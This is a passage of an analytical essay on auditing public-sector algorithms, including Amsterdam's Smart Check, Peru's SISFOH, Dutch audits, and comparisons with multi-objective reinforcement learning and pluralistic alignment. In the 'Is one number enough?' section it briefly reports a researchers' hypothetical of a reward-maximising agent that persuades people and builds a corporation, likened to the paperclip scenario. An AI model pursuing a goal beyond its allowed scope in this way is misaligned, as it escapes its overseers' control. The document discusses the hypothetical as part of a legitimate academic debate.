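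Part of this was foreseeable. More than half of the training files carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance in data where half the files were positive. The odds are 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of real applications are positive and nothing else changes, the odds fall to

1.27 × 7/93 ≈ 0.096

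which is a chance of about 9%. The city would then be investigating people at the threshold of whom roughly ten in eleven had done nothing to justify it. The true figure could be quite different, because caseworkers probably missed some cases and the training files were not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and that raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

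Smart Check was a partial success for auditing. The decision to stop was a success because Amsterdam kept the promise in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens, and accepted a negative answer despite years of work. But the bias test before the pilot failed to predict what would happen. An auditor who had certified the reweighted model based on that test would have approved a system that soon wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others.

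The pilot also replaced the caseworkers' screening completely, so the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications. A public value audit should have caught this. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it would have known whether applicants were better off without the model. Stopping the pilot meant going back to the caseworkers' screening, which had a known bias against women.

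### Peru's household targeting system

Peru's Sistema de Focalización de Hogares (SISFOH) classifies households as not poor, poor or very poor, and many welfare programmes use the result to decide eligibility. The design builds in consistency, since officials everywhere are supposed to apply the same criteria. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a 2026 study of the system by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi. They argue that AI can change how a government defines a social problem, whom it regards as deserving, and how it justifies its decisions, as well as helping it carry out its policies. They say public administration must balance public benefit, political legitimacy and the capacity to act, much as in Moore's triangle, and that AI alters all three.

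Officials begin by turning poverty into data. GIJN's *Investigating Missing Pensions*, in which journalists from the Peruvian outlet Salud con Lupa describe their investigation, explains that SISFOH uses a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things officials can observe, such as housing type, access to basic services and ownership of certain goods. *AI drifting and converting emergency policies* (Gualdi and Ong, 2025) adds vehicles, private health insurance, salaries and electricity consumption to the list.

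Suppose the test estimates from a household's brick walls, refrigerator and electricity bill that its four members spend 1,840 soles a month, or 460 each, and the cut-off is 450. All four are classified as "not poor". One is a grandmother who has no income and whose relatives give her almost nothing, but the test assesses the household as a unit and doesn't measure how its members share their money. The classification also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A slightly smaller electricity bill might have lowered it to 440 each, and all four would have been classified as poor.

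In 2020 the government offered 380 soles (about $110) to households that had lost work because of the pandemic lockdown, and relied on SISFOH's classifications to find them. The data predated the pandemic, so a street vendor classified as "not poor" could lose all her income and still be ineligible. Gualdi and Ong report that errors, both wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions, affected nearly 10% of recipients.

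A former deputy minister said that artists, informal workers and people who had lost their jobs needed help, "but they weren't poor!" In the ordinary sense, some of these people had presumably just become poor. The deputy minister was using the database's definition of "poor", which is the kind of change that concerns Cordella and Gualdi. An official who thinks this way will regard a hungry family outside the category as a special case, and may not ask whether the category is wrong.

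The government later extended the subsidies through what a former minister called "reverse targeting". For one subsidy, officials started with the national identity register, removed everyone recorded as having a formal job, and paid the rest. People no longer had to be classified as poor to qualify. Coverage became almost universal, although the government never formally changed SISFOH's definition of poverty.

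Gualdi and Ong conclude that the AI itself made the policy hard to change, because so many programmes depended on it. Their evidence is six interviews with senior policymakers, which cannot separate the effect of the software from ordinary administrative habit. A paper register that every ministry relied on might have been just as hard to replace. GIJN also notes that such systems need not be advanced AI. But the argument about categories does not depend on the software's sophistication, and it would apply equally to a more accurate model that predicted the same label.

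Older people are still affected. Between 2020 and June 2025, Pensión 65, a programme for older people in extreme poverty, removed more than 81,000 people whom it later reinstated. The journalists see the reinstatements as clear evidence that these people should never have lost their pensions, which is probably true of many, but some may have become eligible again because their circumstances changed. The figure also leaves out anyone wrongly removed and never reinstated. Some errors had nothing to do with the poverty formula. Peru's Comptroller General found that officials had removed people because of unverified reports of their deaths, and these people then had to prove they were alive.

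SISFOH presents a problem for the second step of an objective audit, in which the auditor compares the objective with the legal purpose. If the rules say that a pension is for people whom SISFOH classifies as extremely poor, the purpose and the proxy are the same, and the auditor will find no gap between them. The auditor needs a separate definition of poverty. The researcher Jonathan Clausen has proposed an index for older adults that covers seven areas, including health, social connectedness and energy. Choosing this index would also be a decision about who deserves help, but comparing the people it identifies with those SISFOH identifies would at least show whom each one leaves out.

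Appeals can correct only some of the errors. Pulitzer Center's *MIDIS Creates a Channel To Report Errors* (2025) describes a directive that lets any person or institution report mistakes or missing information in SISFOH. This should help someone whose form lists a car she does not own, but it won't help the grandmother in the example, because every fact on her household's form is correct.

### The hindsight objection

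Almost any failure, including these three, is easy to describe as a violation of a public value once people know how it turned out. In England, critics said Ofqual had been unfair to individuals. If Ofqual had used the teachers' grades from the start, critics could have said it had been unfair to other year groups and to students with strict teachers. An auditor with a list of 72 values could have explained either outcome afterwards, so such an explanation is not evidence that the list works.

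An audit is informative only if it objects to sound systems less often than to dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems will cause serious harm, and an audit finds a violated value in all 10. If it also finds one in 81 of the 90 sound systems, only 10 of its 91 objections, or 11%, concern a dangerous system. A minister would learn almost nothing from an objection, because 10% of all systems are dangerous. If the audit objects to only 18 of the sound systems, 10 of its 28 objections, or 36%, concern a dangerous system, which is a good reason to delay a launch and look more closely.

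Some of the problems were foreseeable. Before results day, Ofqual (2020) had announced that a school's past results would generally count for more than its teachers' grades, and that the model would not reflect improvement. Anyone could have worked out that an outstanding student at a school with a weak record was likely to be marked down. The problem in Amsterdam was harder to predict. An auditor who listed equal treatment as a concern in 2022 would have named the right value, but the evidence at the time suggested that migrants were likely to be treated unfairly, and the pilot then harmed different people.

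The Netherlands Court of Audit provides some of the best evidence on whether audits can be used to distinguish sound systems from unsound ones. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced the Court's audit framework, which includes ethical aspects. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, and assessed them against the framework. They ranged from simple tools, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, to more complex ones. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks that included poor control over performance and effects, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

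The Court's examination partly answers the hindsight objection. The Court set its requirements before it examined the algorithms, so it could not tailor those requirements to fit a scandal, and a third of the algorithms passed. The minister responsible for digitisation also took immediate action, so the findings were specific enough to act on.

But an algorithm can pass the audit and still cause harm. The Court checked basic requirements, and the risks it reported mostly concern how an organisation builds and runs an algorithm. An agency could fix all of them and still pursue an objective that ignores underpayments. The Court's findings also do not show whether the six algorithms that failed went on to harm more people than the three that passed. Even with data on harm, nine cases would be too few to settle this. If three of the nine later caused serious harm, there would be about a 24% chance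 that all three were among the six that failed, even if failing the audit had no bearing on harm.

The Court's next review covered more systems in less depth. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register. The Court also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. A survey like this cannot show which systems are sound, but it shows that nobody had made a prediction before launch that could later be checked for most of them.

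Dutch inspectors found specific faults in a tool that the probation service uses about 44,000 times a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend. Judges use the resulting reports in decisions about sentences and early release. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people, had not taken proper account of drug use, and had left out serious psychological problems. The tool also relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden. The inspectors found these faults without a public scandal, but the tool had been in use since 2018.

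A technician could have found the swapped formulas by running a few known cases, but no list of public values would have revealed them. A list might have led someone to ask whether Swedish prisoners were a fair basis for judging Dutch suspects. It might also have misled an auditor. After the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch auditor would probably have looked for people whose risk the tool overestimated, but in most cases it underestimated the risk.

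A blind test would answer the hindsight objection more directly. Researchers could collect the documents that agencies wrote before launching, say, 40 little-known systems, half of which later caused serious harm. Auditors who did not know the outcomes would then predict which systems had caused harm. For new systems, the auditor could file a dated forecast before launch and compare it with the results a year later. The forecast would have to state who is at risk and how much harm to expect, because an auditor who wrote only "equal treatment" for every system would seldom be proved wrong.

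## Comparison with multi-objective optimisation

An auditor judges a system from outside, while researchers in multi-objective optimisation would change the system itself to score each goal separately instead of adding the scores together. If a benefits office's software scored savings and due process separately, an auditor could see how much of one the office had given up for the other, and a minister could ask for a different balance.

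### Choosing between three policies

Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action earns one number. In the multi-objective version, it earns a vector, a list with one number for each objective. Adding up these rewards over time, and averaging over chance events, gives the policy's value:

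**V** = (*V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₙ)

Pareto dominance is de Fine Licht's dominance rule applied to these values. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Developers can discard the dominated policies without deciding which objective matters most, but they need a value judgement to choose among those on the frontier.

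Suppose a benefits office scores three policies from 0 to 10 on savings and due process. Policy A recovers as much money as possible and gives no hearings (10, 0). Policy B gives everyone a full hearing and saves nothing (0, 10). Policy C does some of both (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto frontier because, in any pair, each policy scores higher than the other on one objective.

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number, most simply with a weighted sum. The office chooses the policy with the highest

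*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Policy A scores 10*w*₁, B scores 10(1 − *w*₁), and C scores 4 whatever the weights. Since *w*₁ and 1 − *w*₁ cannot both be below a half, A or B always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects C. An official who kept adjusting the weights in the hope of a compromise would only see the service swing from no savings to no due process at *w*₁ = 0.5.

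C loses because it lies below the straight line between A and B. If C scored (6, 6), it would win with any weight on savings between 0.4 and 0.6.

Any single score sets a rate of exchange between objectives, and in a weighted sum that rate stays the same whether claimants start with full hearings or hardly any. A constant rate is reasonable when the objectives have market prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the current prices per kilo. But the survey also describes an owner choosing between a site with one mineral, a site with another, and a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. As with C, no prices would justify that choice.

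Minimum thresholds work differently. The office maximises one objective, here savings, among the policies that meet every minimum:

maximise *V*₁ subject to *V*₁ ≥ *t*₁ and *V*₂ ≥ *t*₂

With a minimum of 3 on each, only C qualifies. Under this rule, no amount of money makes up for a due process score below 3. Once the minimum is met, the rule gives further due process no value, so the office would accept a fall from 9 to 3 to save one more euro. The result also depends heavily on where the office sets the minimum. If it required 5 on each, none of the three policies would qualify.

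The third way is a strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The office keeps only the policies that are best on its top objective, and uses the next objective to break ties. It chooses B if due process comes first and A if savings do. This assumes that no gain on a lower objective can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. Exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives would hardly ever matter. Researchers therefore often allow some slack, *ε*, and keep every policy *π* for which

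max *V*₂ − *V*₂(*π*) ≤ *ε*

where *V*₂ is now the top priority, due process. With a slack of 6, the office can keep C, which is exactly 6 points below the best score, and must reject A. It then chooses C over B because C saves more.

Slack therefore also sets a threshold, but one relative to the best attainable score. If budget cuts lowered the best attainable due process score from 10 to 8, the same slack would let the office's score fall to 2 instead of 4. A fixed minimum would not change, so it is the safer choice for a legal entitlement.

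### A coin toss between A and B

Suppose the office tosses a coin for each claimant, applying A on heads and B on tails. On average this scores (5, 5), so it dominates C and meets the minimum of 3 on both. In the survey's classification, C is worth considering only if the user rules out random policies, because mixtures of A and B can beat it. But half the claimants under the coin toss get no due process.

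The problem is when to apply the judgement of what is acceptable. Let **G** be the result in one case, E the average over cases, and *u* a formula that turns a vector into a single measure of worth, called utility. The office can maximise either

*u*(E[**G**]) or E[*u*(**G**)]

which are the utility of the average result and the average of the individual utilities. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate the difference with a company that edits large numbers of videos and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use and speed. The patient has no use for a good average. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds a commuter, for whom arriving early on some days does not make up for being late on others if the job requires punctuality every day.

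The two formulas always agree if *u* is a weighted sum, but they can disagree if *u* is, for example, the lower of the two scores. The average result of the coin toss is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5. But every individual case is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), both of which have a utility of 0, so the average of the individual utilities is 0. Policy C gets 4 under both formulas.

A benefits office resembles both the company and the patient. It can pool its savings, because they all go into the same budget, but not its hearings, because one claimant's hearing is no use to another. A better rule would therefore be to maximise average savings, provided that every claimant's due process score is at least 3. This rule excludes the coin toss and ranks C above B.

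Averaging individual utilities does not protect an entitlement either. If an office hears 9,800 of 10,000 claimants and each hearing counts as 1, its average is 0.98. A rival system that hears 9,700 but saves more could still score higher if savings count for enough. Savings can then offset the 200 or 300 missed hearings, although each of those claimants had a right to be heard. To protect that right, a limit has to apply to each case. Since every office makes mistakes, claimants who were wrongly denied a hearing also need a way to get one afterwards, which none of these formulas provides.

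A lottery can still be fair for some purposes. Random benefit checks, for example, share out a burden that nobody has a right to avoid. But when people have a right to a hearing, giving each of them a 50% chance of one does not satisfy that right.

Individual limits can also conflict over time. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of 17.5 a day, while the others would receive 28 or 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 a day and around 400 a month. If the skilled worker does the task every day, nobody exceeds the daily figure, but that worker's monthly dose reaches 525. To keep it below 400, somebody else has to do the task on at least 9 days out of 30, at more than 25 a day. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale each, and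 that some problems need several at once. Benefit reviews probably do, because a limit on how much an office may demand in one review does not protect a claimant whom it reviews repeatedly.

### Is one number enough?

Researchers have disagreed about whether intelligent systems need more than one number to represent their objectives. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To minimise hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other animals from stealing them. They defined reward as a single number and wrote that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

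Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations cannot reach every point on the Pareto frontier, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argued that a system with separate rewards can adapt faster when people's priorities change, because it has already learned about objectives that did not matter much before. They were also worried about the safety of an agent that Silver and colleagues had imagined, which earns a reward for each round pebble it collects and might learn to persuade people to help, invent new technologies or build a corporation. Silver and colleagues used the example to show how a simple goal can produce sophisticated abilities, but Vamplew and colleagues compared it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

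The two papers are partly about different questions. Silver and colleagues were explaining where abilities come from, and a system that pursued only savings might well become very capable. For a public service, the more important question is whether savings are the right goal.

Vamplew and colleagues are right about the mathematics of weighted sums, but their case against single numbers in general is weaker. The lower of a policy's two scores is also a single number, and maximising it selects policy C. According to the survey, such formulas are difficult to use in practice because utilities no longer add up step by step, so standard learning methods do not apply, and the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The point about strict priority is correct for quantities that vary continuously. But an office counts money in cents and handles a limited number of claims,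 so a large enough penalty gives the same ranking as strict priority, as it does with limits.

Many multi-objective researchers also accept a single number in the end. The survey assumes that whenever somebody chooses a policy, a formula has turned the vector into one number, even if only in that person's head. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats single-objective and multi-objective learning within one framework, and notes that the details of the utility function may not be available in advance. On this view, the remaining disagreement is about when to fix the number. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, there may be no such number, and keeping the rewards separate would only postpone the objection to a single score.

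Postponing the choice of trade-off is still useful. Vamplew and colleagues recommend a cycle in which the system computes good policies for many trade-offs. An overseer selects one, the system carries it out, and the overseer reviews the result and can switch to another policy without retraining. They point out that engineers are rarely ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for the system once it is in use, so engineers should not choose the trade-off. An agency could combine this cycle with an objective audit, because the cycle would produce the alternative designs that the auditor needs to compare costs.

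### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a system on objectives ranked in strict priority order. For each objective, the method calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's settings to improve that objective fastest. It then looks among the directions that would not worsen any higher-priority objective for the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. Suppose a model has two settings, the gradient for savings is (1, −1), and the gradient for due process, the higher priority, is (0, 1). Following (1, −1) would reduce due process. The closest direction that avoids this is (1, 0), which improves savings and leaves due process unchanged.

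In one test, an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Two older methods scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, a trade-off that a priority order should prevent. The new method completed all three tasks, but its average score for staying on the map was 98, slightly short of perfect, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. The method also protects average performance on each objective, so it has the same weakness as the coin toss. The order is also fixed, a limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so an office could not put speed before a thorough interview just for claimants facing eviction.

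He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, combine the training signals for several objectives with little enough computation to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. Their combined signal is the smallest gain on any objective, or zero if any objective shows no gain. They prove that under certain conditions training converges to a point where no small change improves every objective at once. This guarantee is too weak to rule out Policy A, because nobody can improve its due process without reducing its savings.

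In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the rewards during training instead of fixing them in advance. In one version, the model earns a larger reward when its results enlarge the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes, bounded by a reference point, that the results so far match or beat on every objective. With some settings, this method improved results on every objective. When accuracy had the highest weight, for instance, models trained with one algorithm solved 83.2% of the maths problems under fixed weights and 85.0% under the new method, while their average answer length fell from 701 to 619 tokens (units of text). With equal weights, however, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

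The choice of reference point can matter as much as the choice of weights. With the reference point at (0, 0), policies A and B add nothing to the hypervolume, because their rectangles have one side of length zero, while C adds 4 × 4 = 16. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) leaves C's contribution at 16 but raises those of A and B to 60 each. A developer who picked the reference point for convenience would therefore decide, perhaps without noticing, whether training favours balanced policies or extreme ones.

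In another version, Lu and colleagues shift effort towards the objectives with the most room for improvement. That is sensible for teaching a model to be brief, but in a benefits office, due process could receive less weight because it is hard to improve, regardless of its importance.

Lu and colleagues also tested He and Maghsudi's method, which had done much better than fixed weights in the original experiments. On the maths problems, it reached 36.0% accuracy with the same training algorithm, far below any of the fixed weights. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because its code was not public and Lu and colleagues had to write their own version. An agency would have to test any of these methods on its own cases before relying on a published ranking.

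Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the trade-offs from people instead of asking a developer to set them. Members of a society compare pairs of behaviours, saying which one agrees better with each value and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm learns a shared reward vector from the answers about each value. It uses the overall preferences to group members with similar priorities and to learn a set of weights and a policy for each group.

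So far the members of these societies are simulated. In a firefighting task, 15 members gave different weights to professional standards and to saving lives at all costs. The learned model reproduced about 97% of their overall preferences on new pairs of behaviours. It usually identified four groups when there were actually five, partly because the method favours a short description. In a driving task with 28 members and three values, the model reproduced about 91% of overall preferences, but only 75% of judgements about comfort.

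The method assumes that members nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important they consider it. This is doubtful for public values, since careful scholars disagree about what transparency is. The method also represents everyone's priorities as a weighted sum. Someone who prefers C to both A and B would need a weight on savings below 0.4 to rank C above A, and above 0.6 to rank it above B. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum cannot correctly represent this person's preferences. The experiments could not reveal the problem, because the simulated members followed only policies that a weighted sum can select. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest more flexible models as future work.

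| Work | What the system had to do | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Cross a small map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals | A programmed reward for each task |
| He and Maghsudi | Write long film reviews that were also positive, or long replies that were also funny or harmless | Length, and other models trained to judge tone or harm |
| Lu and colleagues | Solve maths problems and write database queries | Rules that checked each objective, such as accuracy, brevity and clarity in maths |
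| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Rescue people from a simulated fire; drive a car across a grid | Agreement with simulated people whose weights the researchers had chosen |

None of these tasks closely resembles a public service. The researchers could define success themselves, whereas an agency may not know whether a claimant it refused was entitled. Nobody in the experiments had a legal right to anything. Qiu and colleagues trained their agent for a million steps, but an agency can't make a million trial decisions about real claimants. Its agent would have to learn from a simulation or from past decisions, which may contain mistakes.

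### Hood's families in the mathematics

Only some of the values in Hood's three families are quantities that an optimiser can increase. Others fit better as limits, and a few fit neither form. The classification below is a judgement about how the values work in a benefits office.

| Value | Family | Best form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money and staff time | Sigma | Quantity | Savings may shift work to claimants |
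| Claimants' time | Sigma | Quantity, with a maximum for each person | The office seldom records it |
| Notice, reasons and a hearing | Theta | Limit in every case | A hearing can be an empty formality |
| Equal treatment | Theta | Limit on differences between groups | Measures of fairness can conflict |
| Legitimacy and consent | Theta | Neither | They depend on how people made the decision |
| Service in a foreseeable emergency | Lambda | Limit in each scenario | Somebody has to choose the scenarios |
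| Adapting to the unforeseen | Lambda | Neither, though spare staff are a rough proxy | Nobody can list what to test |

Sigma values fit multi-objective optimisation best, since money and time are already numbers and an office can usually add them up. Theta values need one kind of limit for individual cases, such as a right to reasons, and another for cases taken together, such as equal treatment of groups, which an auditor can't check from a single file.

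Averages are especially misleading for Hood's lambda values. An office that pays everyone on time except in one week every ten years is punctual in 99.8% of weeks, even if the late week is the one after a flood. A limit could require the office to pay at least 90% of claimants on time in a simulated flood. That would help with floods, but the lambda values also include the ability to adapt, which matters most in emergencies that nobody thought to simulate.

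Legitimacy doesn't fit into multi-objective optimisation because it depends on how a policy was adopted, which the results don't show. Suppose two offices adopt policy C, one after parliament has debated the minimum standard of due process and claimants have had a chance to object, the other because a contractor left a default setting unchanged. The policy scores (4, 4) in both offices, and each claimant would get the same treatment from either, so no formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, writing that multi-objective reinforcement learning "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy". They propose applying hard limits such as legality and privacy first, optimising within them, and sending any remaining conflicts to people who are accountable for the decision.

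A developer could try to add legitimacy as another entry in the vector, perhaps using a survey of public trust. But trust is a proxy for legitimacy, and an agency can raise it with good publicity without changing its procedures. The office would also need to set a weight or a minimum for the new entry, and people could ask who chose it. Some parts of a legitimate procedure can work as limits. For example, software can refuse to run until the agency has published its objective and a named official has approved it, but it can't establish whether anyone listened to the objections.

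### What each approach adds

Multi-objective methods can show exactly how much a limit reduces savings. If the office requires no due process, the most it can save is 10. If it requires any minimum score up to 4, the most it can save is 4, and above that it can save nothing. A minister can see from these figures that raising the minimum from 1 to 4 would not reduce the maximum saving, which is hard to see from a list of values. The methods can also compare thousands of policies, far more than an auditor could, and show when no choice of weights will produce the compromise that officials say they want.

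Multi-objective optimisation starts from a given set of objectives, scores and limits. A public value audit examines which values should be included, whether each score measures what it should, whether a limit protects every person or only holds on average, and who set that limit. Without an audit, an office could calculate the best possible trade-offs between savings and due process and still never look for underpayments.

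An auditor who knows the service may also find that a conflict is less severe than it looks, because an optimiser can choose only among the actions available to it. Suppose a caseworker points out that a short telephone hearing before each suspension would prevent most mistakes, and that this policy, D, would score (8, 7). D dominates C, and a weighted sum would select it for any weight on savings between about 0.27 and 0.78. Once the office added the telephone hearing to the system's list of possible actions, it would no longer have to choose between saving money and hearing people.

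## Comparison with pluralistic alignment

Even when a minister knows the trade-offs of a stricter limit, other reasonable people may prefer a different one. Developers usually train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and a single score learned from many people tends to average their differing views. Researchers on pluralistic alignment study how to design AI to reflect several legitimate sets of values instead.

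### Three forms of pluralism and a late form

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
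- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully follows a perspective that somebody has chosen, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the third form as

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *g* the group of people the model should match. The left side is the model's probability of giving the answer, and the right side is the group's.

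Suppose people who file a benefit form late owe a £100 penalty, and 30% of the public would waive it for someone who was a week late because of moving house. A model that matches this distribution waives the penalty with a probability of 0.3. Of 1,000 applicants with identical circumstances, about 300 pay nothing and 700 pay £100. If two of them compare letters, the chance that they received different decisions is

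2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

This breaches equal treatment, because nothing about the applicants justifies the difference. The office also could not give an honest reason for it other than a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. The office could remove the randomness by always using the most common answer, but then all 1,000 applicants would pay and the views of the 30% would have no effect.

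Human officials also disagree, so in many offices the result already depends on who handles the case. A defender of matching the distribution of human judgments could point to this, but managers treat the inconsistency as a fault, and an applicant can appeal by citing a similar case. Matching the distribution would make that inconsistency part of the model's objective.

Overton pluralism doesn't work here either, because officials cannot send an applicant a decision letter saying she may owe £100 or nothing. It also treats popular agreement as a test of what is reasonable, but officials have to follow the law. If the law allows waivers only for illness or bereavement, an official cannot waive the penalty for someone who moved house, even if many people would.

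Steerable pluralism fits best. The office sets one policy and the model applies it to everyone. But the result depends on who does the steering, since applicants would choose a lenient perspective and officials might each choose their own. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, show how much depends on this choice. In their method, a language model scores each possible response on several attributes from 0 to 1, and a formula selects the response whose scores are closest to a target. Suppose charging the penalty scores 1.0 for authority and 0.2 for care, and waiving it scores 0.3 and 0.9. With a target of (0.9, 0.4), the distances are

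- charge: √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22
- waive: √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78

so the applicant pays. With a target of (0.5, 0.8), the two distances swap and the applicant does not. Whoever sets the target has decided the case, much like someone who sets the weights in a weighted sum.

### Where each form fits

All three forms are more useful for work that comes before or after an official decision.

| Form | Suitable work | What an auditor should check |
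|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | Summarising a consultation; setting out options for a minister | Whether a serious argument is missing, or a weak one looks stronger than it is |
| Chosen perspective | Applying a published policy; drafting an argument for one side | Who chose the perspective, and whether the model follows it |
| Distribution of views | Piloting a survey or a new letter | Which population the data describe, and how old they are |

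If 4,000 people respond to a consultation on penalties, a summary should include an argument that only three disabled claimants made. Overton pluralism requires this if the argument is reasonable. Earlier systems produced a range of views by combining several models that each represented a community, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this directly. The main danger is false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that models struggle to do this. Some questions also have a correct answer. A claimant who asks whether she has to declare a new job, for example, needs to know what the law says.

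An adviser who represents claimants can reasonably steer a model towards the claimant's side, because nobody expects an advocate to be neutral. A minister might ask for the best case for a penalty and then the best case against it.

A model that matches the distribution of people's responses is useful for estimating how many would misread a draft letter. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard alignment training can make models worse at reflecting the spread of human opinion, so an assistant trained this way may represent the public poorly. An agency would still have to test the letter on some real people, and it could not count simulated answers as consultation responses.

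### Does a model follow the office's own policy?

An office that steers a model towards its policy needs to know whether the model follows it. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested this by comparing how organisations and language models weigh information. They used logistic regression to estimate the weight that an organisation's past decisions gave to each fact about a case, did the same for each model's decisions, and compared the two lists of weights by their cosine similarity:

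cos *θ* = (**b**ₒ · **b**ₘ) / (‖**b**ₒ‖ ‖**b**ₘ‖)

where **b**ₒ contains the organisation's weights and **b**ₘ the model's. The result is 1 if the relative weights are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if an office gives an applicant's record a weight of 3 and illness a weight of 1, and a model does the reverse, the similarity is 6/10 = 0.6.

The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. The case profiles used 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. The similarity between the court and the ten models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general benchmark results predicted it. Telling the models how the court had weighed the features greatly increased the similarity for some of them, in one case from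 −0.21 to about 0.70. Similarity was closely correlated with accuracy (*r* = 0.85), so in this test accuracy was a fairly good guide to how the models decided.

The second test used decisions on consumer credit in Germany in the 1990s. Weller and Barkett compared five models on 600 applicants, half of whom the lender had rated as good risks and half as bad. The models' accuracy was between 44% and 54%, but the share of applicants they rated as good ranged from 5.5% to 68%. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

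| | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Applicants rated good | 5.5% | 68.0% |
| Good risks rated bad, of 300 | 276 | 101 |
| Bad risks rated good, of 300 | 9 | 209 |

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so two models with similar accuracy can burden very different people. An agency that bought the first model would turn away almost everyone, while with the second it would approve most of the bad risks.

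This is weaker evidence about values than it looks, because the models were bad at the task. On a sample that is half good and half bad, a model that decides at random is right about half the time, whatever its approval rate. A simple regression on the lender's decisions reached 71.5% accuracy. The result shows that models with similar accuracy can follow different policies, but it doesn't show how often this happens among models that can do the task.

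The credit test also raises the question of whether an organisation's past decisions deserve to be copied. In its decisions, the lender gave sex and marital status about as much weight as housing or length of employment, and also gave weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. When Weller and Barkett told the models about the lender's policy, the models moved towards its use of legitimate facts, such as the length of the loan, but not towards its use of sex, marital status or foreign worker status. Weller and Barkett could not tell whether the models' training had taught them not to discriminate or whether they were unable to adopt the policy for other reasons.

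For a public body, high similarity to past decisions is good only if those decisions were lawful. A model that copied the Dutch tax office's unlawful treatment of parents would have scored well on similarity.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

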